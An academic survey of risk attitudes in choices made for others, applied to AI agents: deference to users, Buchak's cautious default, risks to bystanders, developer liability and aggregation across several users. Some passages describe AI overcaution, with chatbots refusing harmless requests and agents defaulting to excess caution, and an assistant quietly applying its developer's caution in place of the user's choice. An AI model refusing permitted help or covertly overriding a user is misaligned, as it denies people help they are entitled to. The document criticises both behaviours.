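Human advisers can also refuse to act against their scruples. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that a financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help him do it. An assistant that openly declines a task likewise leaves the decision with its user, but it takes that decision away from her if it quietly applies its developer's caution instead.

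### What people do when they choose for others

If people generally deferred to one another's risk attitudes, that might be some evidence of a shared norm. Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision making for others involving risk*, reviewed and pooled studies comparing the risks people take for others with those they take for themselves. Some earlier studies had found more risk-taking for others, some less, and some no difference.

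*(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) gives a small pooled difference between the risks people take for themselves and for others, d = 0.10, or a tenth of a standard deviation. For hypothetical scenarios with high stakes, the effects were much larger and had the opposite sign, from −0.66 to −0.78. So choosing for someone else seems to make people bolder in some settings and more cautious in others.

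Other meta-analyses also found that how much risk people take for others depends on the setting. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 78 effects from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. It found no overall difference between choices for oneself and choices for others, but people took less risk for others in medical decisions and more in interpersonal ones. Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) quotes a smaller analysis by Pavel Atanasov, covering 28 effects from 18 studies. Choices for others were slightly more cautious on average (d = 0.15), but the difference appeared only when people could lose something (d = 0.33).

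Mayiwar ran four preregistered experiments in Norway with 1,337 people, including 271 financial advisers, who regularly choose for others. The advisers considered a pension investment either for themselves or for a client, and their choices did not consistently differ between the two cases. In all four experiments, participants' choices showed the same wording effect as in Tversky and Kahneman's epidemic problem, so a model that learned to invest by imitating advisers like these could pick up that effect.

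The average difference between people's choices for themselves and for others is weak evidence of whether they defer to others' risk attitudes. Suppose half of a population is cautious and half is bold, and each person chooses for a randomly selected stranger. Half of the choices will be cautious whether everyone defers perfectly to the stranger's attitude or everyone follows their own, so the average difference is zero in both cases.

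A more informative finding from Polman and Wu, as Thoma reports it, is that people's choices for others had little relation to their predictions of what those others would choose. This suggests that people often aren't even trying to defer. Thoma observes that only the permissive view avoids concluding that people regularly fail in their obligations when they choose for others. This only slightly supports the permissive view, because people do regularly fail in their obligations. Many people who choose for others may also never have considered whether the other person is more cautious than they are.

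### Whether caution is a means or an end

The argument that deference serves a person's interests depends on what a risk attitude is. Buchak treats it as a way of pursuing what one values. Stefánsson and Bradley disagree, as does Weirich, because their theories let a person care about chances or riskiness for their own sake.

Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the difference with a story about a cautious client who learns that her financial adviser made an extremely risky bet with her retirement savings. The bet could have lost everything, but it paid off and earned her slightly more than a safer investment would have. She lost nothing she valued if her caution was only a means of getting money, but she did lose something if she also dislikes having her savings at risk. Whether the adviser wronged her is a separate question, since he may have needed her consent in either case.

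Suppose the client has savings of 100, values every unit equally and has the risk function r(p) = p². The adviser stakes all of it on a bet with an 80% chance of returning 130 and a 20% chance of returning nothing, and the bet wins. Its expected value was 104, but it was worth only 0.64 × 130 = 83.2 to her, so she would have kept the 100.

If caution is only a means, she is 30 units better off than if the adviser had left her savings alone. If it is an end, suppose that bearing the risk was as bad for her as losing 20.8 units, the gap between 104 and 83.2. She is then still 9.2 units better off. So even on the second view, she may have no complaint about the outcome. Her complaint is about the decision, because the adviser gave up 100 units for a bet that was worth 83.2 to her at the time.

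The original story is a poor test of the first view because the bet was so reckless. That view, which treats caution as a means, permits only gambles that a reasonable person with the client's goals might take. Few reasonable people would risk their whole retirement for a slightly larger sum, so the adviser can be faulted on either view. Thoma instead uses the two treatments, supposing that someone picks the riskier one for a cautious patient and she loses no years. Since either treatment was a reasonable choice, whether she lost anything depends on whether she valued safety for its own sake.

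Feelings about risk can also make the distinction harder to see. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two travelers, Pat and Matt, who hate waiting in airports equally and hate missing flights equally. Pat arrives three hours early and Matt one hour early. Some of Pat's caution may come from the stress of cutting it close, but that stress is part of how the trip goes for her, so an assistant has to count it on either view. The client who heard about the bet only after it had paid off felt no stress while her money was at risk, and the two views differ on whether she lost anything else.

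### What each answer implies about deference

If caution is one of a person's ends, the case for deferring to her risk attitude is strong. Any reason to respect her wishes about outcomes, such as that she knows what is good for her or that it is her life, is also a reason to respect her wishes about risk.

If caution is a means, the argument from interests fails. A sister who picks the riskier treatment is still reasonably pursuing what the patient wants, more years of life. This is awkward for Buchak, who holds both that risk attitudes are means and that we should defer to them. In later work with Nebel, which Thoma cites, she argues that when reasonable risk attitudes rank two gambles differently, it is indeterminate which gamble is better for a person, whatever her own attitude. On that account, the safer treatment isn't determinately better for the cautious patient, so deferring to her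 needs a different justification.

Autonomy might provide a reason to defer, because people can care about how others pursue their goals on their behalf. But not every habit calls for deference. Thoma imagines someone who always takes the left of two equally good heads of lettuce. A friend who shops for her has no reason to do the same, and wouldn't disrespect her by taking the one on the right. If a risk attitude is a habit like this, overriding it isn't disrespectful either.

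Her risk attitude is probably more than a taste. Nothing important depends on which lettuce she gets, but the two treatments could leave her with very different lives. Thoma suggests that a person's caution may be part of her character and important to her identity. Or it may be, as Murray and Buchak argue, something like a resolution about how much weight to give to better and worse possibilities. But a resolution normally puts pressure on the person who made it, and it's not clear why it should bind someone acting for her. A cautious person might even want a bolder representative, as people sometimes do when they hire a negotiator.

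People's risk attitudes may be partly means and partly ends. Thoma warns that deference could then apply to one part and not the other, and that the two parts would be hard to tell apart in practice. An assistant that learned its user's caution from her choices would have evidence only of their combined effect.

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Others* (Zhou 2026), a Princeton thesis, applies the dispute to the regulation of therapeutic AI. Zhou replies with the firmer position that deference is the only appropriate response when a patient's attitude is known. This is plausible for medical treatment, where the patient would normally decide and bears the result. It is less plausible as a rule for every kind of agent, because someone who regards her caution as only a means to an end may not want her agent to copy it.

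### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI agent that put these views into practice, proxies and off-the-shelf tools. The developer calibrates a proxy to its user's risk attitude. A tool exists to bring about good results, and the developer fixes its risk attitude or limits the available range. Users control a proxy through this calibration and a tool by choosing among versions whose past performance they can inspect.

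The proxy model fits the view that caution matters for its own sake, and it fits deference to the user's risk attitude. The tool model fits the view that caution is a means, along with a permissive or required attitude. A design can also combine the two, for example by starting risk-neutral and becoming slightly more cautious as it learns about a cautious user.

An assistant that sends email and arranges meetings is a natural proxy, especially if recipients don't know an AI is writing. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that a representative has a special duty to act as the person would, a duty that a doctor or travel agent does not have. Suppose a cautious freelancer would accept a client's first offer, but her assistant demands a third more and threatens to turn down the job. The client agrees and she earns more, but the client now sees her as a hard bargainer, and she may have trouble recognizing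 the message as her own. If the client had walked away, she could reasonably have denied that the ultimatum was hers.

The assistant should defer to the user's risk attitude because it acts in her name, whether or not she values caution for its own sake. The proxy model can therefore be right even if risk attitudes are only means to other ends. A tool that never acts in its user's name may still have reason to defer if she minds the risk itself.

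### Managing retirement savings

The example of retirement savings seems to support the tool. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that if most people picked each investment themselves, they would choose safe ones and end up with much less money. They reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab of hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014, in which $10,000 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and about $892,000 in an aggressive one. The aggressive portfolio's largest loss was 44.4%, compared with 14.0% for the conservative one.

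Clatterbuck and colleagues treat this as a conflict between giving users control and giving them good results. Financial advisers usually handle it by offering expert-managed packages of investments. But a simple calculation shows that part of the conflict is between two things the saver herself wants.

Suppose she values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p². Each year she can choose a safe fund that grows by 2%, or a stock fund with an even chance of gaining 25% or losing 10%. Over a single year, the stock fund is worth −10 + 0.25 × 35 = −1.25% to her, so she prefers the safe fund. If she chooses it every year for 30 years, she ends up with 1.8 times her starting sum.

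Now suppose she compares the totals after 30 years. If returns are independent from year to year, staying in the stock fund is worth about 4.6 times her starting sum, even under the same cautious risk function. The stock fund has about a 10% chance of leaving her with less than the safe fund would.

If she cares about her income in retirement, a savings manager that copied her yearly choices would therefore follow the wrong preferences. It could serve her better by keeping her risk attitude and applying it to the 30-year totals. This weakens the savings case as an argument against deference, though the system still has to find out which of her preferences matters more to her.

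Some savers will still prefer the safe fund after seeing the 30-year figures. They haven't overlooked their long-term aim, so a developer needs a better reason to override them than the higher average return. The experts who design the Schwab menu also limit the choices they will endorse, so it contains no portfolio made up entirely of bonds or entirely of stocks. Such a limit is easier to justify if savers can take their money elsewhere.

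A cautious person may want a bolder representative, so one practical way to choose between the models is to ask users how they want an agent to act for them. The freelancer might want an agent to handle her email as cautiously as she would, but to manage her pension more boldly. An agent that followed both instructions would respect her autonomy, even though it would copy her risk attitude only when handling her email. Her answer would also be better evidence of what she wants from an agent than her past gambles, which show only how she chooses for herself.

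## Setting a default for unknown attitudes and limits for reckless ones

An assistant needs a default attitude to risk when it can't find out its user's, perhaps because she is a new customer or can't be reached when a decision comes up. If the assistant knows her attitude but the attitude is reckless, a developer may not want to build an agent that acts on it.

### The risk principle

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) proposes what she calls the risk principle. Under this principle, someone choosing for another person should use that person's risk attitude if they know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

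Buchak gives the example of an acquaintance whose sore shoulder causes him moderate pain. He is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would ease a pulled muscle slightly and do nothing for a spasm. Buchak thinks he could reasonably choose either treatment for himself, but that anyone choosing for him should use ice, even if they would use heat on their own shoulder. They should use heat on him only if a pulled muscle were unlikely enough.

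Suppose intense pain has a utility of 0, moderate pain 4, mild pain 5 and relief 10. Heat has an expected utility of 5 and ice 4.5, so a risk-neutral helper would use heat. If r(p) = p² is the most cautious reasonable function, heat is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and ice is worth 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.25, so a helper following the risk principle would use ice. That helper would switch to heat once the chance of a spasm exceeded about 64%, while a risk-neutral helper would switch at about 45%.

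Buchak thinks unknown risk attitudes should be treated differently from unknown tastes. Someone buying ice cream for an acquaintance can pick chocolate or vanilla, and learning that most people prefer chocolate could sway her. But if she is deciding whether to take a risk for the acquaintance, learning that most people would take it should not sway her if a sizeable minority would refuse. This is a demanding rule for a company with data on millions of users. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* describes an alternative, in which the chooser takes reasonable steps to find out the person's attitude and then acts on a best guess. The company's data would improve that guess, but under Buchak's rule the data matter only if they show what this particular user is like.

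Buchak also leaves open what counts as knowing someone's attitude, and whether knowledge is enough without consent. An assistant might infer from a user's spending that she is bold with money, though she has never agreed to let it take risks for her. If consent is required, the cautious default should stay until she agrees to change it.

### Why the default should be cautious

Buchak's justification is that we should consider what no one could fault us for. We may choose an option unless some reasonable person would reject it as too risky. Thoma objects that a bold person might fault us for being too cautious, and that it isn't clear why this complaint counts for less.

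Buchak's reason is that the chooser owes the person an explanation whenever another option would have turned out better. Heat on a pulled muscle leaves the acquaintance at 0 when he could have had 5, and ice on a spasm leaves him at 4 when he could have had 10. The second shortfall is larger, so a risk-neutral helper uses heat. But Buchak holds that people who end up worse off deserve a stronger justification, and "it might have been a spasm" sounds irresponsible as an answer to someone in intense pain. She doesn't go as far as maximin, because people who end up fairly well off still deserve some explanation. If the acquaintance thinks the risk is worth taking, that justifies heat however things turn out.

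This explains the asymmetry, but a bold person could object that giving up a good chance of relief to avoid some extra pain was a bad trade, and that her complaint is as serious as anyone's. Buchak would have to answer that the complaint counts for less because the bold person is in a better position, but that is the cautious weighting she disputes. The argument will probably persuade only people who already agree with Buchak about the ice.

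Buchak later defends the risk principle by appealing to whichever possible future self turns out worst off. One objection is that this defense would require caution even for someone known to be bold. Thoma adds that it would be circular in Buchak's larger project, because that project uses the risk principle to derive a theory of fair distribution between people.

The 2017 paper suggests a reply to the first objection. The possible futures all belong to one person, and she may give up the claims of her unlucky self because she will bear the loss. The reply is weaker when the choice may change her. Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, observes that moving from farm work to factory work, for example, may alter someone's attitude to risk. The unlucky future self may then no longer accept the bargain her earlier self made. Buchak (2026) later argued, in a conference talk,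 for a single schema that covers known and unknown attitudes and ties both to distribution between people.

### When reasonable attitudes disagree

Buchak doesn't specify which risk functions are reasonable. Suppose they are r(p) = pᵏ with k between 1 and 2, and the choice is between a treatment that shortens life by two years for certain and one with a 10% chance of shortening it by 18. The riskier treatment is then worth −18 + 18 × 0.9ᵏ.

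| k | Value of the riskier treatment | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.80 | Riskier |
| 1.12 | −2.00 | Equal |
| 1.5 | −2.63 | Safer |
| 2 | −3.42 | Safer |

The ranking changes at a k of about 1.12, so the safer treatment ranks higher across nearly nine-tenths of the range, and the other ranks higher only for attitudes close to neutral. The safer treatment also ranks higher under the risk principle, which uses k = 2.

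On Nebel and Buchak's view, by contrast, neither treatment is determinately better for the patient, because reasonable attitudes to risk favor different treatments. This holds when the safer treatment's guaranteed loss is between 1.8 and 3.42 years. Every risk function in the range favors the safer treatment below 1.8 years and the riskier one above 3.42.

The risk principle requires the safer treatment everywhere in between, which is hard to accept near the top. If the certain loss is 3.4 years, only functions with a k above about 1.99 favor the safer treatment. The principle still requires it, even though that means 1.6 fewer years of life on average. The range doesn't show how many people have each attitude. Very few might be that cautious, whereas Buchak's intuition was about a sizeable minority.

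The default also depends heavily on where the range of reasonable attitudes ends. If k = 3 counted as reasonable, an AI following the principle would accept a sure loss of up to 4.88 years to avoid the gamble. Whoever decides how much caution is reasonable therefore sets the default for every user whose attitude is unknown.

If Nebel and Buchak are right, the risk principle can rest only on the claim about what we owe people who end up badly off, not on the patient's interests. Their proposal still suggests a useful procedure. An assistant could evaluate a choice at both ends of the reasonable range of risk attitudes, act if the answers agree, and ask the user if they don't. When one option is certain, checking the two ends is enough, because the gamble's value falls steadily as k rises. The assistant would need the cautious default only when the answers differ and it can't ask. Even then,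 the default suits rare, serious choices better than frequent small ones, where a cautious user has reason to prefer something close to risk neutrality.

### People with only bad options

Caution may be the wrong default for someone whose safe option is bad. In *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, Hecht (2021) argues that we may sometimes choose a riskier option for another person even if it doesn't maximize her expected utility. The chooser must have a justification that the person could accept however the gamble turns out, and Hecht thinks this is easier to find when every option is bad. As Thoma reports the argument, the gamble must offer the person a chance of rising above the threshold of a minimally decent life.

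Suppose a decent life begins at a welfare level of 10. Someone can have 4 for certain, or a gamble that gives her 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Expected utility favors the gamble if its chance of success is above 40%. The risk principle, with r(p) = p² as the limit, requires a chance above 63%. Hecht's argument could permit the gamble at 35%, because it is her only way to reach a decent life. She might accept that justification even after losing.

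A skeptic could say that this is a point about value. If a decent life matters so much, reaching it should count for more than 10, and if it counts for more than about 11.4, expected utility also favors the gamble at 35%. Hecht's claim is distinctive only if the permission remains once the decent life is given its full value.

Jonker reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about vulnerable people. He writes about economic development, where an aid agency or employer makes decisions that matter much more to the people affected than to itself. He thinks those people should take part in the decision wherever possible. Where they can't, or where taking part wouldn't reveal their real attitudes to risk, he proposes a Vulnerability Veto, which requires the decision-maker to reject the option that puts vulnerable people at more risk, other things being equal. If two options have the same expected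 effect on their wellbeing, she must choose the one with the better worst case.

The veto is weaker than Buchak's principle. At a 40% chance of success, it favors the certain 4, unless the chance of a decent life counts as a further reason for the gamble. At 50%, the expected benefit is larger, and Jonker's rule allows the gamble, while Buchak's, with the same limit, still forbids it.

Jonker and Hecht may also have different people in mind. Jonker calls someone vulnerable if a setback would push her into poverty, and he cites evidence that short shocks can trap people there. A person just above the poverty threshold has a great deal to lose, whereas Hecht's argument is most convincing for someone already below it, who has less to lose and a decent life to gain. A default that made the same choice for both as "vulnerable users" would probably serve one of them badly.

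An assistant can't reliably infer a person's risk attitude from her income. *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on decision making* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2025) describes some findings that link poverty with risk aversion and others that link it with risk taking. Asking her is better, but Jonker warns that people have reason to misstate their attitudes to someone with power over them. Workers competing for a job may claim to be comfortable with dangerous conditions. Similarly, a loan applicant may sound bolder to a lender's AI than she would to an assistant that works only for her.

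### Where reasonableness ends

Buchak distinguishes coherent attitudes from reasonable ones. A person who would rather see the world destroyed than have her finger scratched may have consistent preferences, but something is wrong with her values. Risk attitudes can also be coherent but unreasonable. Buchak's example is someone who misses many good things because she always stays at home to avoid a driving accident. She gives too much weight to the worst case. Buchak thinks we can recognize clear cases of reasonable and unreasonable attitudes, even though we can't draw a precise line between them.

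Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, proposes that a preference is reasonable if someone concerned only with the interests of the person who holds it would have no grounds to criticize it. This is a good test for choices that affect only the user, but a gamble could pass it and still be wrong because it might harm someone else.

Power functions make it easy to compare attitudes toward rare disasters. If the worst outcome has a small probability q, r(p) = pᵏ gives it a weight of about k × q, so k = 2 roughly doubles its weight and k = 1/2, or √p, roughly halves it. If a developer required k to be at least 1, an agent using these functions would never give the worst outcome less weight than its probability. That limit seems too strict for a user who wants to spend $20 on lottery tickets, but it is easier to defend when she could lose her home.

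Buchak leaves open whether we should defer to a person's known risk attitude when it is unreasonable. Cibinel notes that a firm opponent of paternalism might defer even to irrational preferences, while others would override them. A developer can often avoid choosing between these positions by having the agent explain the danger and openly decline to help.

### Risks to other people

Suppose a user is late for an appointment and tells her self-driving car to speed. Arriving on time is worth 1 unit to her and arriving late is worth 0. Speeding will get her there on time unless the car crashes, which has a 0.015% chance of happening and a utility of −10,000. The expected utility of speeding is about −0.5, so a risk-neutral user would accept being late. If her risk function is r(p) = √p, the risk-weighted expected utility of speeding is about +0.25, so she would tell the car to speed.

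If she were alone on an empty road, the question would be how far to defer to a bold user. But a pedestrian gains nothing from her punctuality and faces an added chance of injury. Keeping to the speed limit is at least as good for him however things turn out, and better if the speeding car would have hit him, so no risk attitude, however bold, would make him prefer that she speed. The developer can therefore refuse the instruction without deciding whether √p is reasonable.

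All driving endangers pedestrians to some extent, so the developer can't forbid every risk to people who don't benefit from a particular trip. But pedestrians benefit from living in a society with cars, and traffic rules limit the danger they accept in return. A driver who breaks those rules imposes more than her fair share of risk on them.

Other cases involve a choice between harms to a bystander. Jonker imagines a rescuer who must get through a neighbor's front door to save someone from choking. He can kick it down, or blow it open with a small chance of burning down the neighbor's house. Jonker argues that the two actions can differ morally even if the expected harm to the neighbor is the same, because the neighbor may reasonably care more about the worst case. With r(p) = p², a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 is as bad as a certain loss of about 2, twice the expected loss.

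An agent will seldom know how cautious a bystander is. If the risk principle applies to bystanders too, the agent should use the cautious default for them instead of copying its user's risk setting, even when it knows that the user is bold.

### The developer's duties and liability

Clatterbuck and colleagues devote the second of their three papers to developers. They warn that agents with reckless attitudes can expose developers to legal, reputational and moral liability, and can create "responsibility gaps" in which nobody is accountable for a harmful action. They say an agent can become reckless if its developer calibrates it to a reckless user or designs it badly. Developers can prevent reckless calibration by limiting the available settings, and can detect bad design through testing.

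The paper covers duties of care to users and to society, including duties that arise when users misuse an agent, and it discusses recklessness and negligence as separate failings. Lawyers usually call someone reckless if he knowingly takes an unjustified risk, and negligent if he fails to take the care that a reasonable person would. By those definitions, a company that knowingly let the car speed past pedestrians because its user was late would probably be reckless. A company that never checked how its agent weighs rare disasters might be negligent, even if it meant the agent to be cautious.

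The user's consent only partly protects the developer. In many legal systems, a person who knowingly accepts a risk has a weaker claim if she is hurt, but she can't waive a stranger's claim. This is another reason to keep a user's settings for her own risks separate from the settings for risks to others.

Human professions also limit what clients can ask for. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that the American Bar Association holds lawyers to explicit standards, while a personal assistant mostly works out the terms with the client. A developer could likewise set firm limits for an agent that handles legal or medical matters and looser ones for an agent that books restaurants.

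### What too much caution costs

Clatterbuck and colleagues also ask whether developers should default to more risk-averse models. Liability gives developers a reason to do so, but it can make them too cautious. Suppose an agent is choosing treatment for 1,000 patients whose risk attitudes are unknown. The safer treatment means a certain loss of 3.4 years of life, and the riskier one carries a 10% chance of losing 18. If the agent picks the riskier treatment for everyone, about 100 patients lose 18 years each, or 1,800 years in total, and any of them might sue. If it picks the safer treatment, the patients lose 3,400 years in total, but none suffers a disaster that might lead to a complaint. A developer that counted only complaints would choose the safer treatment, and its users would lose about 1,600 more years of life than under the riskier one.

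The risk principle would allow this if k = 2 is reasonable, but it also limits how cautious a default may be. An agent that judged every option by its worst outcome would accept a guaranteed loss of 17 years to avoid the gamble. No reasonable patient would want that, so a developer couldn't defend it as caution on the patient's behalf.

Refusing to help can also look safer than it is, which may be one reason chatbots sometimes turn down harmless requests. If an assistant declines to advise the man with the sore shoulder, he stays in moderate pain whichever injury he has. Ice would leave him no worse off if he has a spasm and better off if he has pulled a muscle, so even the most cautious patient would rather have the advice.

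## Choosing for several people with different risk attitudes

A single choice sometimes affects several people, as when a family shares a travel assistant or a pension fund uses one AI system to invest for thousands of members. If those people differ in how cautious they are, the AI has no single risk attitude to defer to. It needs a rule for combining their attitudes or preferences, and each of the main candidate rules violates a principle that most people would want to keep.

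### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic answer in 1955, for people who all maximize expected utility. His aggregation theorem assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the preferences of "society", meaning whoever chooses for the group, satisfy them too. It also assumes ex ante Pareto. If everyone affected prefers one gamble before the outcome is known, society must prefer it, and if everyone is indifferent, society must be indifferent. It follows that society ranks gambles by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities:

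V(L) = a₁EU₁(L) + a₂EU₂(L) + … + aₙEUₙ(L)

Society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is, so its ranking can depend only on people's expected utilities. Mixing two gambles averages each person's expected utilities, and society's, in the same proportion. Society's expected utility must therefore be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

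Harsanyi took the utilities to measure well-being, so he thought he had proved a form of utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that utilities derived from choices between gambles also reflect people's caution. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) defend Harsanyi's interpretation. They start with an observer who ranks riskless options by total utility, and show that under Harsanyi's conditions she must evaluate social states by a weighted version of that total. Their key step assumes she can extend her ranking to gambles without breaking those conditions. This assumption seems to exclude people who are cautious about well-being itself, who are the source of the difficulty here.

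The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that a social planner can respect people's preferences both before and after the uncertainty is resolved if the probabilities are given, but not in general if people have to form their own. Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, gives an example. Under one policy, Kit washes up if it rains and Jocelyn washes up if it doesn't. Jocelyn expects rain and Kit doesn't, so both like the policy. Their agreement deserves little weight, since it depends on conflicting beliefs about who will do the work. An AI could remove this kind of agreement by giving both of them the same forecast, but that wouldn't make them equally cautious.

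### Ann and Bob

The philosopher Simon Blessenohl showed in 2020 that different risk attitudes cause a conflict even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (Cibinel, 2022) summarizes his result as showing that we must sometimes choose either an act that everyone likes less than some alternative or an act that is sure to turn out worse than some alternative.

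An example with one fair coin shows this. Ann is cautious, with r(0.5) = 0.25, and Bob is risk-seeking, with r(0.5) = 0.75. An AI must choose X or Y for both of them. The numbers for X and Y measure well-being on a scale that allows comparisons between people.

| Option | Heads | Tails | REU for Ann | REU for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Ann 4, Bob 10 | Ann 4, Bob 0 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Y | Ann 10, Bob 6 | Ann 0, Bob 6 | 2.5 | 6 |

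Both prefer X, so ex ante Pareto requires the AI to choose it. But if the coin lands heads, X leaves one person with 4 and the other with 10, while Y leaves one with 6 and the other with 10. If it lands tails, X leaves them with 0 and 4, and Y with 0 and 6. If it doesn't matter which person gets which amount, Y has the better distribution however the coin lands. Statewise dominance, applied to the group, therefore requires the AI to choose Y.

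Ann and Bob agree on X for opposite reasons, Ann because it spares her a risk and Bob because it gives him one. Neither need be mistaken about anything, which distinguishes their agreement from the similar-looking one about the washing up, where Jocelyn and Kit can't both have the right forecast.

The simplest rules for combining their attitudes give these results:

| Rule | Value of X | Value of Y | Choice | Principle it gives up |
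|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add each person's own REU | 11.5 | 8.5 | X | Statewise dominance |
| Use r(0.5) = 0.5 for both (neutral, and also their average) | 9 | 11 | Y | Ex ante Pareto |
| Use the most cautious attitude, r(0.5) = 0.25, for both | 6.5 | 8.5 | Y | Ex ante Pareto |

The business ethicist Tobey Scharding has proposed using the average attitude of the people affected, which is neutral here. Pettigrew prefers a weighted average that gives more influence to cautious people, which would put r(0.5) between 0.25 and 0.5. With any single risk function, X is worth 4 + 10r(0.5) and Y is worth 6 + 10r(0.5). Y is therefore always worth 2 more, so a compromise between Ann's attitude and Bob's can never select X, the option they both want.

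Adding the individual REUs does select it, but this rule can make an AI avoid free information. Suppose the AI could look at the coin before choosing. On heads, X would total 14 and Y 16. On tails, X would total 4 and Y 6. The AI would choose Y either way. But before looking, it values X at 11.5 and Y at 8.5, so it would rather not look. Nebel makes this objection to a related rule in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020). He accepts that an agent may have reason to avoid partial information that could mislead it, but here the information is complete and leads to the same choice either way.

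### Combining preferences or combining attitudes

The rules in the table belong to two procedures that Mogensen (2022) distinguishes in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. The first aggregates risk attitudes by combining people's risk functions into a collective function and applying it to the group's total well-being. The second aggregates preferences by evaluating each person's prospects with that person's own risk function and then combining the results.

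Under expected utility theory, the procedures always give the same answer, at least for a utilitarian choosing for a fixed group, because the sum of people's expected utilities equals the expected value of their total utility. Under REU they can give different answers even when everyone has the same risk attitude. In Mogensen's example, two people with r(p) = p² can each have 5 for certain, or a coin flip can give one of them 11 and the other nothing. The total is certain either way, 10 without the flip and 11 with it, so any collective risk function favors the flip. But each person values the flip at only 0.25 × 11 = 2.75, so their REUs add up to 5.5, compared with 10 if each gets 5 for certain. Aggregating preferences therefore favors the certain option.

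Mogensen argues that anyone who cares about respecting other people's risk attitudes should aggregate preferences. Buchak's risk principle covers only choices for one individual, but it is meant to avoid imposing risks that people could reasonably reject. An AI that averaged Ann's and Bob's risk attitudes and then chose Y would impose an option that each of them would refuse.

Pettigrew replies, as Mogensen reports, that when the aim is to maximize total well-being, any plausible theory must choose the flip, since it is certain to produce a larger total. Utilitarians already have to override unanimous preferences in some cases where people disagree about probabilities. Mogensen leaves open that the flip might be the right choice, but denies that respect for people's risk attitudes could be the reason for it. This seems correct. A company may be able to justify a system that applies an average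 attitude by the total benefit it produces, but it can't claim that the system defers to its users.

Aggregating preferences has a drawback for Mogensen too. If only the goodness of outcomes matters morally, and it doesn't matter who gets which amount, nothing can justify choosing X over Y. Aggregating preferences fits better with moral theories that require a choice to be justifiable to each person.

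It also has trouble when a choice affects who will exist. A person who might never be born has no level of well-being in some outcomes, so she has no REU. Mogensen considers a repair that calculates REUs for each possible population and then takes a risk-weighted average across populations. In one of his cases, a gamble is worth 6.67 under this rule, but only 4.55 if one of its three equally likely outcomes contains an extra person with a life worth living. The value drops because the extra person puts two outcomes in the same population, and REU can give different values when outcomes are grouped differently. A policy model that used this rule would count the extra good life as a loss because of this grouping.

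### How general the conflict is

Ann and Bob have opposite attitudes, but giving everyone the same cautious attitude wouldn't remove the conflict. Mogensen adapts an example from Nebel in which two people both make the Allais choices. One option gives the first person a sure million and the second a 10% chance of five million. The other gives the first person the gamble with a 1% chance of nothing, and the second an 11% chance of a million. Each person prefers what he or she gets under the first option. Yet the tickets can be arranged so that, whichever one is drawn, both options pay the same two amounts and differ at most in who gets which:

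| Ticket | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | $1 million and $0 | $1 million and $0 |
| 90–99 | $1 million and $5 million | $5 million and $1 million |
| 100 | $1 million and $0 | $0 and $1 million |

If it doesn't matter who gets which outcome, the options are equally good on every ticket, so dominance rules out preferring either. But ex ante Pareto requires preferring the first. The same problem arises for any theory that permits the Allais choices, not only REU.

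Differences in risk attitude create problems for an even wider range of theories. Bradley derives a conflict from three conditions that look mild. Under outcome anonymity, two distributions are equally good if they differ only in who gets which amount. Under state dominance, an option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. The third condition is a weaker version of ex ante Pareto that applies only when the two options differ just in who gets which amount in each state, or when each option gives everyone equal amounts in every state. This restriction answers the complaint that Pareto ignores inequality, because the options it compares don't differ in how equal they are.

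Ann and Bob illustrate the proof. Suppose one option gives Ann the coin flip between 10 and 0 and Bob a certain 2.5, while a second option swaps these. In each state, both options give the same two amounts and differ only in who gets which, so anonymity and dominance make the options equally good. Ann is indifferent between them, since the flip is worth exactly 2.5 to her. If Bob preferred either one, Pareto would make that option better, so he must be indifferent too. But he values the flip at 7.5, so he prefers the second option, which is a contradiction. The argument works for any pair of people and any prospect, so everyone must rank all prospects in the same way.

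Bradley's proof assumes that the rankings are complete, transitive and continuous, but not that anyone maximizes expected utility. He concludes that the rankings of what is good for each person must be facts about what is good for her, or an evaluator's judgments about it, and cannot simply be her preferences. His further results also rule out the Allais pattern. An AI that accepted all three conditions would have to judge prospects by a common standard and ignore its users' caution, which is close to the required view of choosing for one person.

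Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, find a similar conflict without combining anyone's interests. They ask only how well off a person is in a given situation, and they find that three principles conflict. The first is statewise dominance, and the second is that a person is better off with a prospect she prefers. The third is that risk attitudes are irrelevant when there is no risk, so two people who rank sure outcomes the same way are equally well off with the same sure outcome.

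No ranking satisfies all three principles. By the third, Ann with 10 is as well off as Bob with 10, and the same is true if both have 0. By dominance, Ann facing the coin flip is then as well off as Bob facing it. They are also equally well off with a certain 5. But Ann is better off with the 5 than with the flip, while Bob is better off with the flip, so they can't be equally well off in both cases. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove this for people whose interests follow expected utility, and say that the main argument also applies to other theories. The conflict also affects choices for a single person whose risk attitude is still unknown, such as a member of a future generation.

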